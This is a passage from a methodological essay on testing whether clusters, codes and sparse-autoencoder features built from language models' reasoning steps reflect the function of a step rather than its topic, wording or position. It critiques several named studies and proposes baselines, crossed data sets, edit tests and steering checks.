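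With generated problems, the researcher picks the operations first and then writes the text around them. The labels are useful only if the generator varies the topic and the operation independently. In DeepMind Mathematics, a set of generated problems that Goudarzi and colleagues use, the topic often largely determines the operations. If all probability problems required one operation and all algebra problems another, a code for the topic would agree perfectly with the function labels. A generator can avoid this by writing as many addition problems as multiplication problems for each topic, such as shopping, trains and recipes. It also has to vary the phrasing, or a word such as "each" will appear in every multiplication problem.

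### People and judges

People can label functions that no program contains, such as abandoning an approach. They are slow, and they disagree about borderline steps. Researchers usually measure agreement between two labellers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a language-model judge each label 100 steps, and each calls 80 of them calculations and 20 of them checks. They would agree on 68 steps by chance. If they agree on 84, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Even with 84% agreement, the judge has found only 12 of the person's 20 checks. A code that contained exactly those 20 steps would be only 60% checks by the judge's labels. Agreement is worth reporting separately for each function, because a single κ doesn't show this gap, and for each subject, because a judge may do well on arithmetic and badly on law.

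Language models are cheap enough to label every step, and they can also draw up the list of functions. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) collected 6,897 steps from two reasoning models' solutions to competition mathematics problems, splitting the text at blank lines. GPT-4o-mini read the steps and suggested 162 names for the types of step in one model's solutions and 179 for those in the other's. The researchers merged these by hand into 13 types (an appendix gives the number as 13 to 14), including problem restatement, definition recall, formula substitution, exploration, self-talk and verification.

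In Belkhiter and colleagues' examples of this merging, "Confirmation" went under verification for one model and under self-talk for the other. "Calculation" went under formula substitution, but "Final Calculation" went under final answers. With such a list, the opening addition in the coat problem and the closing addition in the banana problem could get different labels, and a code that correctly grouped them would score lower. Belkhiter and colleagues want to know when a model can stop reasoning, so a label that partly reflects a step's place in the solution suits their purpose. If the same labels were used to test function codes, codes could score higher just for tracking position.

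They also checked how consistent the labels were. GPT-4o-mini labelled 1,000 steps five times, and the agreement between runs, on a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.78. Its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, 0.46 with Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.39 with Mixtral 8x22B. Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini is a reliable annotator and attribute the lower values to the variability of smaller models. That may explain the result for Mixtral, whose agreement between runs was only 0.59, but not the result for Llama, whose agreement between runs was 0.72, almost as high as GPT-4o-mini's. Llama and GPT-4o-mini seem to apply the list differently, and without labels from people, the comparison can't show which of them is right. Agreement between runs can't show this either, because a model that always made the same mistake would get a perfect score.

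### When the judge reads the words that formed the cluster

A judge reads the same wording that the quantiser used, so their agreement can be circular. Suppose 100 steps begin with "Let me check", but only 60 of them check anything. In the other 40, the model just repeats its result. A quantiser that uses text embeddings may put all 100 under one code because they share an opening. If the judge also relies on the opening, it might label 95 of them as checks. The code then appears to be 95% checks, when the true figure is 60%.

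Codes built from hidden states have the same problem to a lesser degree, since hidden states also carry information about the words. One remedy is to delete the opening phrase before the judge reads the step. Another is to define the function by something verifiable, for example counting a step as a check only if it recomputes an earlier value.

The test is more circular when the judge works from a description of the cluster. In Venhoff and colleagues' study, one model writes the description and another uses it to sort sentences. The first model has instructions, printed in an appendix, to look for common linguistic patterns and to mention specific words and phrases that are common in the examples. For one of the smaller models, it described a category called "Reevaluation Signals" as sentences that typically begin with "Wait, but", "But wait" or "hold on". The sentence that activates this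 category most is "Wait, but wait." A judge can recognise such sentences by their first words, without considering what they do in the reasoning.

The first model's prompt may also have influenced what it counted as a function. The prompt has an optional slot for five example categories, and the model's descriptions, for several reasoning models, keep ruling out the same five things: planning, hypotheses, assumptions, definitions and expressions of uncertainty. These are probably the five examples. They seem to have shaped the descriptions, which the judges score. Venhoff and colleagues say that the labelling does not bring in prior assumptions about which mechanisms should exist, because the SAE forms the clusters, but that reason applies only to the clusters.

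### Venhoff and colleagues' three scores

Venhoff and colleagues evaluate each taxonomy with three scores, all from GPT-4.1-mini:

| Score | Task for the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Decide from the description whether sentences belong to a category | Average F1 |
| Completeness | Rate from 0 to 10 how well a sentence fits its category | Average rating |
| Independence | Rate from 0 to 10 how similar the functions of two categories are | Share of pairs with low similarity |

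F1 is high only if the judge finds most of a category's sentences and wrongly includes few others. Despite its name, completeness does not directly measure coverage. The SAE assigns every sentence to some category, so a missing function would show up only as a poorer fit.

Before averaging the three scores, Venhoff and colleagues rescale each one so that the worst of a model's combinations of layer and size gets 0 and the best gets 1. A taxonomy can therefore have a high average and still be poor, if the alternatives for the same model are worse.

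A taxonomy that sorted sentences by subject could score well on all three. If the categories were legal, medical and algebraic sentences, a judge could easily tell them apart, the sentences would fit their descriptions, and the descriptions would differ. Venhoff and colleagues tell the consistency judge to disregard a sentence's topic and consider its function, which is the closest they come to controlling for topic. Their appendices on training, scoring and human validation contain no comparison of the categories with the questions or subjects the sentences came from.

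Such a comparison might well have found something, since at least four of the nine taxonomies contain a category specific to law. The taxonomy for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has "Articulating Conditional Legal Hypotheses", for if-then statements about liability and contracts, and also "Conditional Causal Reasoning", whose examples are if-then statements about the money supply, interest rates and temperature. The legal description also stresses speculation, but it still looks as if one function has been split by topic. A smaller, five-category taxonomy for another model has a single category for conditional reasoning.

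MMLU-Pro labels its questions by subject, so the control would take little work. The judge could sort sentences from a single subject into those inside and outside a category. If the consistency score dropped sharply, the judge had been relying on the subject.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how well their judges agreed with people. Agreement on the three taxonomy scores was between 0.45 and 0.52, measured by kappa or correlation depending on the score. On well-defined categories, it rose to a kappa of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.92. The judges are therefore less trustworthy when categories are unclear, which is when a taxonomy most needs checking.

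Venhoff and colleagues also report that 14 of 15 categories for the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model matched names given by one person. Eight matches were exact and six were partial. In the partial matches, the person tended to name a subject, so these only weakly support the claim that the categories are functions. Venhoff and colleagues do not say who decided what counted as a match. The taxonomy they publish for this model and use for steering has ten categories, and two titles they quote from the human comparison are not among them. The 14 matches therefore seem to describe a different SAE from the one they used later.

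### Clusters of whole solutions

Goudarzi and colleagues did much more to test what their clusters mean. They selected 3,800 problems, with up to 200 for each topic label, from DeepMind Mathematics, MathQA, the grade-school collection GSM8K, and two collections of competition problems, MATH and NuminaMath. Eight open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters each solved every problem, which gave 30,400 solutions.

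After a model wrote a solution, the researchers ran the text through it again to record the activity and importance of the model's components. They averaged these measurements over the whole solution, not over each step, to get the solution's signature. They then compressed the signatures to 20 dimensions and ran k-means separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and source, choosing the number of clusters, from 5 to 12, that gave the highest silhouette score.

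K-means can beat random groupings even when the data has no groups, so beating them in all 40 combinations is weak evidence that the signatures form distinct groups. For example, if points are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half gives an average silhouette of about 0.63, while a random split gives about 0. The silhouettes in the study ranged from 0.12 to 0.32, though they aren't directly comparable with 0.63 because silhouettes tend to be lower in more dimensions. The signatures may not form distinct groups, since all eight models ended up with five clusters for the MATH problems. That was the lowest number allowed, so fewer clusters might have scored better.

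For the judge test, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each saw five solutions from a cluster. A cluster counted as coherent if the judge named a specific approach that at least four of the five shared and that did more than repeat the topic label. The judges also assessed 80 control bundles:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real clusters judged coherent | 185 of 225 (82.2%) | 174 of 225 (77.3%) |
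| Control bundles judged coherent | 5 of 80 (6.2%) | 9 of 80 (11.2%) |

The controls rule out judges finding a shared approach in whichever five solutions they are given, but they don't rule out topic or wording as the explanation. The five real solutions are those nearest the centre of a cluster, so they are unusually alike in whatever the cluster is based on, while the five controls are drawn at random from the other clusters. If the clusters reflected fine-grained topic, such as problems about work rates, the real bundles would contain similar problems with similar solutions, and a judge could reasonably name a shared approach. A fairer control would take five solutions from different clusters that match the real bundle in topic label and are about as similar to each other in wording.

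The judges also seem to have been lenient at times. The paper's examples include a cluster of grade-school problems whose solutions are described as computing quantities by multiplication or division and then combining them in a final step. In one of the five problems, three children draw pictures, and the solution only adds. Another asks for one player's number of free throws, so there is nothing to combine at the end. Read strictly, the description fits three of the five solutions, one short of the four that the rule requires.

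The MATH results are the best evidence against explaining the clusters by topic. None of the 40 clusters was topic-pure, yet the judges found 77.5% and 70.0% of them coherent. Broad topics such as geometry and algebra can't explain this coherence, although narrower subjects still could.

Goudarzi and colleagues report that 81.8% of text clusters and 36.9% of activation clusters are topic-pure. GSM8K inflates both figures because it has only one topic label. It accounts for 43 of the 83 topic-pure activation clusters, and without it the activation figure drops to 22.0%. If GSM8K also accounted for 43 text clusters, the text figure would drop only to about 77%, so removing GSM8K would widen the gap between text and activations.

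But low topic purity is not evidence that the clusters are organised by approach, because random groupings and clusters based on solution length would also mix topics. The evidence for approach comes from the judges, and the study reports no judge results for the text clusters. If the judges found a specific shared approach in most text clusters too, the activation-based clusters would have no demonstrated advantage in capturing approaches. Running that test would be much more informative than comparing against another random grouping. Goudarzi and colleagues test the approach directly by changing the prompts, in an experiment discussed in the next section.

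### Baselines that a code has to beat

A score for agreement with function labels says little until we know how well simpler descriptions of a step would do:

| Baseline | How to build it | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Cluster the steps by word frequencies | The codes may contain only wording |
| Position | Use the step's place in the solution as its code | The codes may only mark beginning, middle and end |
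| Untrained model | Use hidden states from a copy of the model with random weights | Training contributed nothing to the match |
| Control labels | Give every distinct wording a random function | The codes may track wordings instead of functions |

Each baseline should have as many codes as the codebook it is compared with, since more codes usually make the labels easier to fit. Word counts and position are also worth combining in one baseline, since each is a strong baseline on its own in Jeong and colleagues' results. Codes over whole solutions also need a length baseline.

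The untrained model's hidden states depend on the words of a step and their order. Two steps with nearly the same wording will therefore often get similar vectors, and clusters of these vectors can look sensible to a reader even though the model can't reason. Neither Venhoff and colleagues nor Goudarzi and colleagues report this baseline.

Control labels come from the study of probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from hidden states. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, so they subtract its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. One could adapt this to codes by giving each distinct opening phrase a random function. If the most common function under each code were right for 70% of steps with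 the real labels and 60% with the random ones, most of the apparent success would come from grouping steps with the same opening.

Shuffling the labels over all steps is a much easier test to pass. Belkhiter and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise three of their step types from the text. With the real labels, average precision and recall were between 0.76 and 0.90. With shuffled labels, the classifiers found almost none of the steps marked as belonging to a type. They take this as support for their taxonomy. It shows that the labels are related to the text, but labels for whether a step begins with a vowel would also pass, because a classifier can learn them from the text and can't learn shuffled ones.

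*Learning How to Cube* shows how a baseline can change a conclusion. The study trains a language model to solve logic formulas by choosing a variable to split on. A judge read the model's reasoning and most often classified it as looking for variables that occur frequently. The model's first choices were among the top 10% of variables by frequency 88% of the time on satisfiable formulas and 70% of the time on unsatisfiable ones, but random choices were in the top 10% about 74% of the time. In half of the formulas, at least 99% of the variables were tied for the highest frequency, so almost any choice would have fit the judge's label. The paper therefore does not treat the model's rates as evidence that training introduced this behaviour.

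The same study reports a rare null result for clustering. The best silhouette score for its reasoning texts was 0.088, close to 0, the value for completely overlapping clusters. Readers could easily miss a weak result like this if a paper reported only cluster names and examples. Reasoning could still have reusable functions that this test didn't detect. All the texts were about the same kind of decision, and each vector represented a whole text, so differences between steps could have averaged out.

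### Unseen questions, topics and data sets

To test transfer, the researcher freezes the function assigned to each code along with the codebook, and then applies both to increasingly unfamiliar steps. Here are some invented results for the share of steps whose function the code predicts correctly:

| Test steps come from | Codes | Word counts | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same questions | 75% | 72% | Very little |
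| Unseen questions | 73% | 70% | Memory of particular questions |
| Unseen topics | 68% | 50% | Reliance on a topic's vocabulary |
| Unseen data sets | 60% | 41% | Reliance on one data set's format and style |

These codes barely outperform word counts on familiar topics, but their advantage appears when the vocabulary changes. Both the codes and the baselines therefore have to be tested on every split. This also guards against being misled by changes in how common the functions are, since any code for addition looks accurate on a data set that consists mostly of additions.

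To test on unseen questions, all steps of a question need to stay on the same side of the train-test split, and so do questions that differ only in their numbers. If the steps are split at random, with 80% in the training set and four steps per solution, 99% of test steps will have another step from the same solution in the training set. Holding out a topic means removing all its questions before building the codebook, since even unlabelled steps can give a topic its own code.

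Few studies use all of these splits. Venhoff and colleagues score their taxonomies on reasoning about MMLU-Pro, which also supplied the training sentences. Goudarzi and colleagues cluster each source separately, so they can't say whether a cluster in MATH corresponds to one in NuminaMath. They could test this by building the clusters on four sources and assigning solutions from the fifth to them. Belkhiter and colleagues test transfer by applying a classifier trained on one model's solutions to other models and data sets. For two further models, however, they train new classifiers on each data set, which shows that the step types are learnable there but not that a single classifier transfers.

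A code that transfers to an unseen data set may still track wording instead of function. A model that introduces its checks with "Let me check" will probably do so in every data set, so a code for the phrase will transfer as well as a code for checking. To separate the two, a researcher has to change the phrase and keep the check, or keep the phrase and remove the check.

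## Changing the content while keeping the function, and the reverse

Ordinary solutions may contain few steps that check a result without a phrase such as "Let me check", or that use the phrase without checking anything, so a researcher usually has to write them. A researcher can do this systematically with a crossed design, which puts the same operation in different stories and different operations in the same story. A functional code should stay the same when only the story changes and change when only the operation changes.

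Suppose one problem asks what 4 hats cost at $3 each, and another asks how far someone travels in 4 trips of 3 km. A model can solve either one by multiplying or by adding repeatedly. The table gives the code that each step should get if the codes follow function, topic or arithmetic signs:

| Step | Function | Topic | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × $3 = $12 | multiply | hats | × |
| $3 + $3 + $3 + $3 = $12 | add | hats | + |
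| 4 × 3 km = 12 km | multiply | trips | × |
| 3 km + 3 km + 3 km + 3 km = 12 km | add | trips | + |
| Four hats at three dollars each cost twelve dollars | multiply | hats | other |
| Three dollars for one hat, then six, nine and twelve | add | hats | other |
| The "3 + 1" offer on hats has expired | other | hats | + |

The four steps written in symbols pair each of two stories with each of two operations, so they can distinguish a function code from a topic code. They can't distinguish a function code from a code for the signs × and +, because both would group these four steps in the same way. The other three steps make that distinction possible, because two use an operation without writing its sign, and one, the expired offer, has a sign but doesn't use that operation.

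A step's position also needs to vary while its function stays the same. In the coat problem, the model can add the prices and then double the sum, or double each price and then add. A code that only marks the end of a solution will match the addition only in the second case.

A crossed set also avoids the main drawback of mean-centring. If every story has one addition solution and one multiplication solution, the average function is the same for all stories, so subtracting the average of a story's two solutions removes the topic without shrinking the difference between the operations.

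### The same deductions in other topics and languages

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, built a crossed data set for logic. GPT-5 wrote 30 abstract deductions of 8 to 16 steps in logical symbols and retold each one in 20 topics and four languages (English, Chinese, German and Japanese). In the weather version of one deduction, thunderclouds develop if moisture converges over the city; moisture is converging, so thunderclouds develop. The finance version has the same structure but concerns whether a company can pay the interest on its debts.

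The researchers ran these texts through six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the last layer's hidden states over each step. They compared three properties of the resulting sequence of step vectors. Position is the step vector itself, and velocity is the change from one step vector to the next. Curvature measures how sharply the path turns at a step:

curvature = 2 sin θ / (distance between the previous and the next step vector)

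Here θ is the angle between the change into the step and the change out of it. A straight path has a curvature of 0. A path that goes one unit east and then one unit north has a curvature of 2/√2, or about 1.41.

Zhou and colleagues then calculated the average similarity of texts that share a deduction, a topic or a language. For position and velocity they used cosine similarity, and for curvature the correlation between the two sequences of values. These are the results for Qwen3 0.6B, with a control in which they shuffled the order of the steps:

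| | Same deduction | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Position, shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Velocity, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The other five models show the same pattern. Across all six, velocity similarity is 0.15 to 0.19 for texts with the same deduction and 0.06 to 0.09 for texts with the same topic or language. For curvature, the ranges are 0.46 to 0.58 and 0.10 to 0.17.

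The position results suggest that clustering uncorrected hidden states is risky, since k-means with four codes would probably return the four languages. The velocity results fit the additive picture of a step vector well. Language contributes similarly to every step of a text, so subtracting one step from the next should cancel it, and the similarity of texts in the same language drops from 0.85 to 0.08. What remains depends more on the deduction than on the topic or language, but a cosine similarity of 0.17 is low, so codes built from these differences could still be noisy.

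The curvature results are the least useful for building codes, although they look the most impressive. Curvature is a single number per step, with no direction. Two texts can turn sharply at the same places while moving in unrelated directions, so a high correlation between their curvatures does not mean their steps share anything a quantiser could use to group them.

Shared wording could also explain much of the effect. GPT-5 had instructions to keep the number and order of the steps, and in the published example the sentence forms are nearly constant across versions. Premises have the form "If …, then …", and conclusions cite earlier steps by number. The English weather text has "From [1] and [5]" where the German one has "Aus [1] und [5]". Texts with the same deduction therefore share a sequence of sentence forms and some digits, while texts with different deductions often do not. The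 shuffled control can't rule this out, because shuffling disrupts the sequence of sentence forms along with the logic.

A stricter version would leave out the step numbers and vary the phrasing, as in "Thunderclouds develop whenever moisture converges". It would also include texts with the same sentence forms in which the conclusion does not follow. Until someone runs it, the results support only the claim that changes between hidden states reflect the form of an argument more than its topic. Zhou and colleagues go further and present the results as a challenge to the view that language models have no genuine understanding. The models in this study also only read GPT-5's arguments, and steps that a model generates itself might behave differently.

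### The same puzzles under other names

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied a model's own reasoning with a different kind of crossed data. In the planning puzzle BlocksWorld, an agent rearranges blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the rules but renames the actions and relations with unrelated words, so that "pick up" might become "attack" and "on top of" might become "craves". They used 300 puzzles, each with 15 sets of names.

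QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles, using an average of about 3,600 reasoning tokens. With one set of mystery names, it solved 35% and used about 16,200 tokens. Its accuracy across the namings ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new names suggested reversible pairs, such as "open" and "close", or formed a coherent domain of their own, such as gardening. Content that suggests a different structure evidently interferes with the model's reasoning.

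To track how the model represents an action, Kharlapenko and colleagues took a 100-token window every 200 tokens of the reasoning. Within each window, they averaged the hidden states of the tokens that name the action and the token just before. They then subtracted the average over all actions in the same naming from each action's vector. Every naming has the same four actions, so the data are balanced and this centring does not distort the differences between functions.

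Vectors for the same action under different names became more alike as the reasoning went on, until their similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Around then, the model typically moves from examining single actions to combining them into plans. In deeper layers, the vectors were by then grouped by action instead of by name. So the hidden states for "attack" gradually come to reflect the word's role in the puzzle.

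When codes are built from hidden states, the same sentence could therefore get a name-based code early in a solution and a role-based code later. A test that pools all steps would average the two, so it would be better to report reuse separately for early and late steps.

Two of the reported patterns partly follow from how the similarities are calculated. Kharlapenko and colleagues compare each naming's vectors with the average over all namings, which includes the naming itself. Even 14 unrelated vectors of equal length would each have a cosine similarity of 1/√14, or about 0.27, with their own average. Centring the vectors also partly explains why the similarity between different actions becomes increasingly negative, from which the researchers infer that the model actively differentiates the actions. The centred vectors for four actions sum to zero, so if a vector's similarity with its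 own action rises to 0.6, its average similarity with the other three must fall to about −0.2 when the vectors are equally long.

Direct comparisons between one naming and the others avoid the problem with the average, and they also show the vectors becoming more alike. But they are not entirely clear either, because the similarity between different actions is about 0.2. Vectors centred over the same four actions should not produce that value, so the researchers may have prepared these vectors differently.

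The convergence may also reflect how the text uses each name. The vectors for stacking and unstacking, which involve two blocks, were closer to each other than to the vectors for picking up and putting down, which involve one. QwQ's base model, which had no reasoning training, showed a similar convergence when it read the same text, so the adaptation seems to come from the context, not from anything specific to reasoning models.

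An action in a puzzle also differs from a reasoning step. "Try picking up the red block" and "check whether the rules allow picking up the red block" mention the same action but perform different functions. The study does show that a model can come to represent a role independently of its name, and codes for functions would require this. From layer 20 onwards, inserting the averaged action vectors early in the reasoning also raised accuracy more than inserting random vectors did. The next section examines this type of evidence.

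### The same problem, solved another way

Goudarzi and colleagues tested the other half of the crossed design by keeping the problem fixed and changing the method. They gave each of eight models 280 prompts: 50 of their original mathematics problems, two paraphrases of each, and 130 requests to solve one of these problems by a particular valid approach. For each model, they clustered the solutions using internal measurements, as in their main study.

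They report two rates. The shift rate, which is the share of problems for which the requested approaches ended up in at least two clusters, was between 60% and 96%. Paraphrase invariance, which is the share of paraphrases that ended up in the same cluster as the original problem, was between 70% and 84% for seven models and 48% for the eighth, Mistral-7B. They conclude that the clusters follow the approach more than the wording.

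The contrast between the two rates looks larger than it is because they are on different scales. The shift rate counts problems, each with several prompts that could move, while paraphrase invariance counts single prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, 16% of paraphrases changed cluster. If two prompts each moved independently with this probability, at least one would move in 1 − 0.84², or about 29%, of problems. With three prompts, the figure is 1 − 0.84³, or about 41%. The 130 requests average 2.6 per problem, so the observed shift rate of 64% should be compared with a figure between 29% and 41%, not with 16%.

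The last column repeats this calculation for all eight models:

| Model | Shift rate | Paraphrases that kept the cluster | Expected shift if approach prompts moved like paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 72% | 48–63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 84% | 29–41% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 78% | 39–53% |
| Ministral-8B | 94% | 82% | 33–45% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 48% | 77–89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 76% | 42–56% |
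| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84% | 70% | 51–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 78% | 72% | 48–63% |

These expected values are approximate. They are too high, especially for Mistral-7B, because the calculation leaves out cases where several prompts move to the same new cluster. It also treats prompts as moving independently. If most of the moves come from a few problems near the border between clusters, fewer problems would be affected, and the expected shift for Qwen2.5-7B could be 16% or less.

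The observed rate is above the expected range for every model, so asking for a different approach probably moves solutions more than paraphrasing does. The effect is large for Ministral-8B, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B the observed 64% is barely above the range, and with only 50 problems its margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

Goudarzi and colleagues could check this without assuming independence, because they have two paraphrases of every problem. They could count how often the two paraphrases end up in different clusters, and then do the same for two of the requested approaches.

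A new approach also changes the wording of the solution, which is a harder problem. A solution that sets up an equation contains letters and equals signs, while one that lists cases contains many short sentences. The paraphrases do not control for this because they reword the problem, and the model may still write almost the same solution, which is all the measurements cover. A better control would ask for the same approach in a different style, such as full sentences without symbols. Clustering the same 280 solutions by their word statistics would also help. If those clusters shift just as often, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the internal measurements.

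The shift rate also tests only whether the cluster changes when the method does. Assigning solutions to clusters at random would also give a high shift rate, though it would fail the paraphrase test. The codes are reusable only if solutions that apply the same approach to different problems fall in the same cluster. The 130 prompts may already allow this test, if several problems share a requested approach such as setting up an equation.

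### Why a sparse code may favour cue words

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* directly tests whether wording alone can activate a supposed reasoning feature. It starts with a theoretical argument that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) capture cues more readily than the rest of the reasoning. Suppose every reasoning text contains a cue, such as the word "wait", that adds a strength of 1 in one direction. The rest of the reasoning is just as strong overall, but varies from text to text and is spread over 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each.

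Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the size of their activations. In the paper's simplified model, the optimal SAE subtracts a fixed amount from each activation and sets any activation smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.25, the cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.75. The varied part, which represents the reasoning, starts out as strong as the cue, but its individual directions exceed 0.25 only about 1% of the time, so only about 0.2% of its squared length remains.

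Top-K SAEs have the same bias. By the paper's bound, when the varied part has 100 directions, a single active feature captures at most about 13% of the varied part's squared length. With 1,000 directions, the limit is about 2%. This matters for codes because they keep only one label per step.

The argument assumes that the cue is constant and the reasoning varies. If addition contributed the same direction to every addition step, as in the additive picture, an SAE would keep that direction as easily as it keeps "wait". So we can't use the theory to determine whether codes capture functions. It does suggest that when a function varies across questions but its usual opening phrase stays the same, the code will probably correspond to the phrase. The paper presents the theory as motivation for its experiments, not as a full description of how SAEs learn.

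### Cue words without the reasoning

The experiments cover 22 configurations of model, layer, data set and selection method. For each, the researchers chose up to 100 features that were much more active on written reasoning than on ordinary web text, and found the words that activated each feature most. They then inserted a few of these words into 500 ordinary 64-token texts, using eight different methods, and compared the feature's activation on these texts with its activation on 500 unchanged ones.

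In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active. In the other eight, which use further models and other ways of selecting features, the share ranged from 43% to 96%. These figures include effects as weak as a rise of 0.2 standard deviations. If activations are roughly bell-shaped, a rise that small means that a text with inserted words would activate the feature more than an unchanged text about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the words had no effect. Counting only large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the share in the main configurations is 23% to 66%. In the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, it is only 1% to 2%.

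Even so, inserting the words can raise mean activation almost to its level on real reasoning. In one configuration of Gemma-3-12B, the mean was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on real reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so a typical case fell well short of real reasoning. Of the main configurations, this one also had the fewest features that responded to inserted words. A weakness of the experiment is that it compares the altered texts only with unchanged ones. A comparison with texts that contain unrelated inserted words would show how much of the rise comes from disrupting the text.

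In a second test, the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote candidate counterexamples for the features that did not respond to inserted words. These were ordinary texts meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to. An ordinary text succeeded if it reached half the feature's highest activation on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase succeeded if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds, with five candidates of each kind per round, and stopped once three of each kind had succeeded.

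The researchers tested 248 features from the main configurations in this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature was active on a text that works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7, but not on a paraphrase that describes the same subtraction without "I need to" and similar phrases. It was also active on a text about stocking a break room with coffee, which begins "To support the developers effectively, I first comprehensively". A code built on this feature would fail in both directions of the crossed design.

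Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One feature was active on instructions for packing china and ironing shirts, which the paper counts as text without reasoning. If the feature represents dividing a task into parts, it should be active on them. Some paraphrases also change more than the wording. For example, "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic" describes the solution, while the original text works through it.

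The standard is also strict, because a few exceptions are enough to fail a feature. If each candidate had a 10% chance of succeeding, the search would find at least three successes among 50 candidates about 89% of the time. But in a count covering 153 of the features, 75% failed within two rounds, or ten candidates of each kind. At a 10% success rate, ten candidates would produce at least three successes only about 7% of the time. Exceptions were therefore easy to find, at least for a language model that had analyzed what activates the features.

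The paper's conclusions cover only single features chosen by contrasting reasoning with ordinary text. They do not rule out features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features. The selection method matters for codes because words such as "wait" and "let's" easily distinguish reasoning from web text. A codebook divides text that is all reasoning, so these words help it only if they are more common in some steps than in others. Venhoff and colleagues' categories also come from far smaller SAEs than the paper's, which have at least 16,384 features. We can't assume that their categories would fail as often, but the "Reevaluation Signals" category, which typically opens with "Wait, but", is an obvious one to test.

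### Running the same test on a code

To test a code, a researcher freezes the codebook and finds the phrases that are much more common under the code than elsewhere. The next step is to edit steps that played no part in building the codebook. For a code that supposedly stands for checking and whose steps often begin with "Let me check", the predictions are:

| Edit | If the code follows checking | If the code follows the phrase |
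|---|---|---|
| Remove the phrase from a real check | keeps the code | loses the code |
| Add the phrase to a calculation | does not get the code | gets the code |
| Keep the phrase but replace the check with a new calculation | loses the code | keeps the code |
| Move a check to another story | keeps the code | keeps the code |

Each edit needs a control edit that changes the text about as much. Suppose adding "Let me check" moves 40 of 100 calculations to the checking code, while adding an unrelated phrase of the same length moves 4. Suppose also that 70 of 100 real checks keep the code when the phrase is removed, compared with 92 when the text is reworded but the phrase stays. The phrase affects the code, but most checks keep the code without it, so the code depends on both the phrase and the act of checking. Reporting these rates is more informative than calling the code genuine or spurious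 after a few counterexamples.

Each edit must verifiably preserve or change the step's function. For an arithmetic step, a program can confirm that the reworded version still computes 40 + 30. For a checking step, a person who doesn't see the assigned code could confirm that the reworded version still recomputes an earlier value.

If the codes are built from hidden states, the researcher has to run the edited text through the model again, including everything that comes before the step. If the codebook uses mean-centring, it is simplest to subtract the average of the unedited solution, because recalculating the average would shift every other step as well. In a four-step solution, each of the other steps would move by a quarter of the change to the edited one, which could give some of them a new code even though their text is unchanged.

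## Steering a model with the vector behind a code

A code for checking could pass all of these editing tests and still have no effect on how the model checks. Suppose activation along one direction in the hidden states is high whenever the text contains a check, while a second direction determines whether the model goes on to check something. The two are correlated in ordinary reasoning, so a code based on the first direction predicts checks well, but changing only that direction would not change the model's behaviour. Labels and edited text can't reveal this, because they don't change one direction without the other.

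Steering can test whether the vector behind a code affects the model's behavior. If adding the checking code's vector to the hidden states produces more checks, that direction can cause them. Removing the direction from the hidden states is a separate test. If the model still checks as often as before, it doesn't depend on that direction.

### From a code to a vector

The simplest vector is the average hidden state of the steps under a code minus the average of all other steps. This difference also includes any confounds of the code. Suppose the function part of the hidden state is +2 for addition and −2 for multiplication, and the question part is +3 for shopping and −3 for travel. If 80% of the additions come from shopping problems and 80% of the multiplications from travel problems, the two averages differ by 4 in the function part and 3.6 in the question part. Adding this "addition vector"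 pushes the model towards shopping almost as strongly as towards addition.

A code built from text embeddings, as in CIRF, has no vector in the space of the model's hidden states. To get one, the researcher has to run the steps assigned to that code through the model and average their hidden states.

Many studies pick the steps by keywords such as "wait". *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this dilutes the vector. Whether a model backtracks at a given point is partly random, so a keyword may mark a place where the model would usually have done something else. One remedy would be to generate several continuations from each point and keep only the points where the behaviour recurs.

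Instead of averaging, one can train a vector until adding it makes the model's output match a target. This finds directions that affect behaviour, but the trained vector may reflect the target more than the code.

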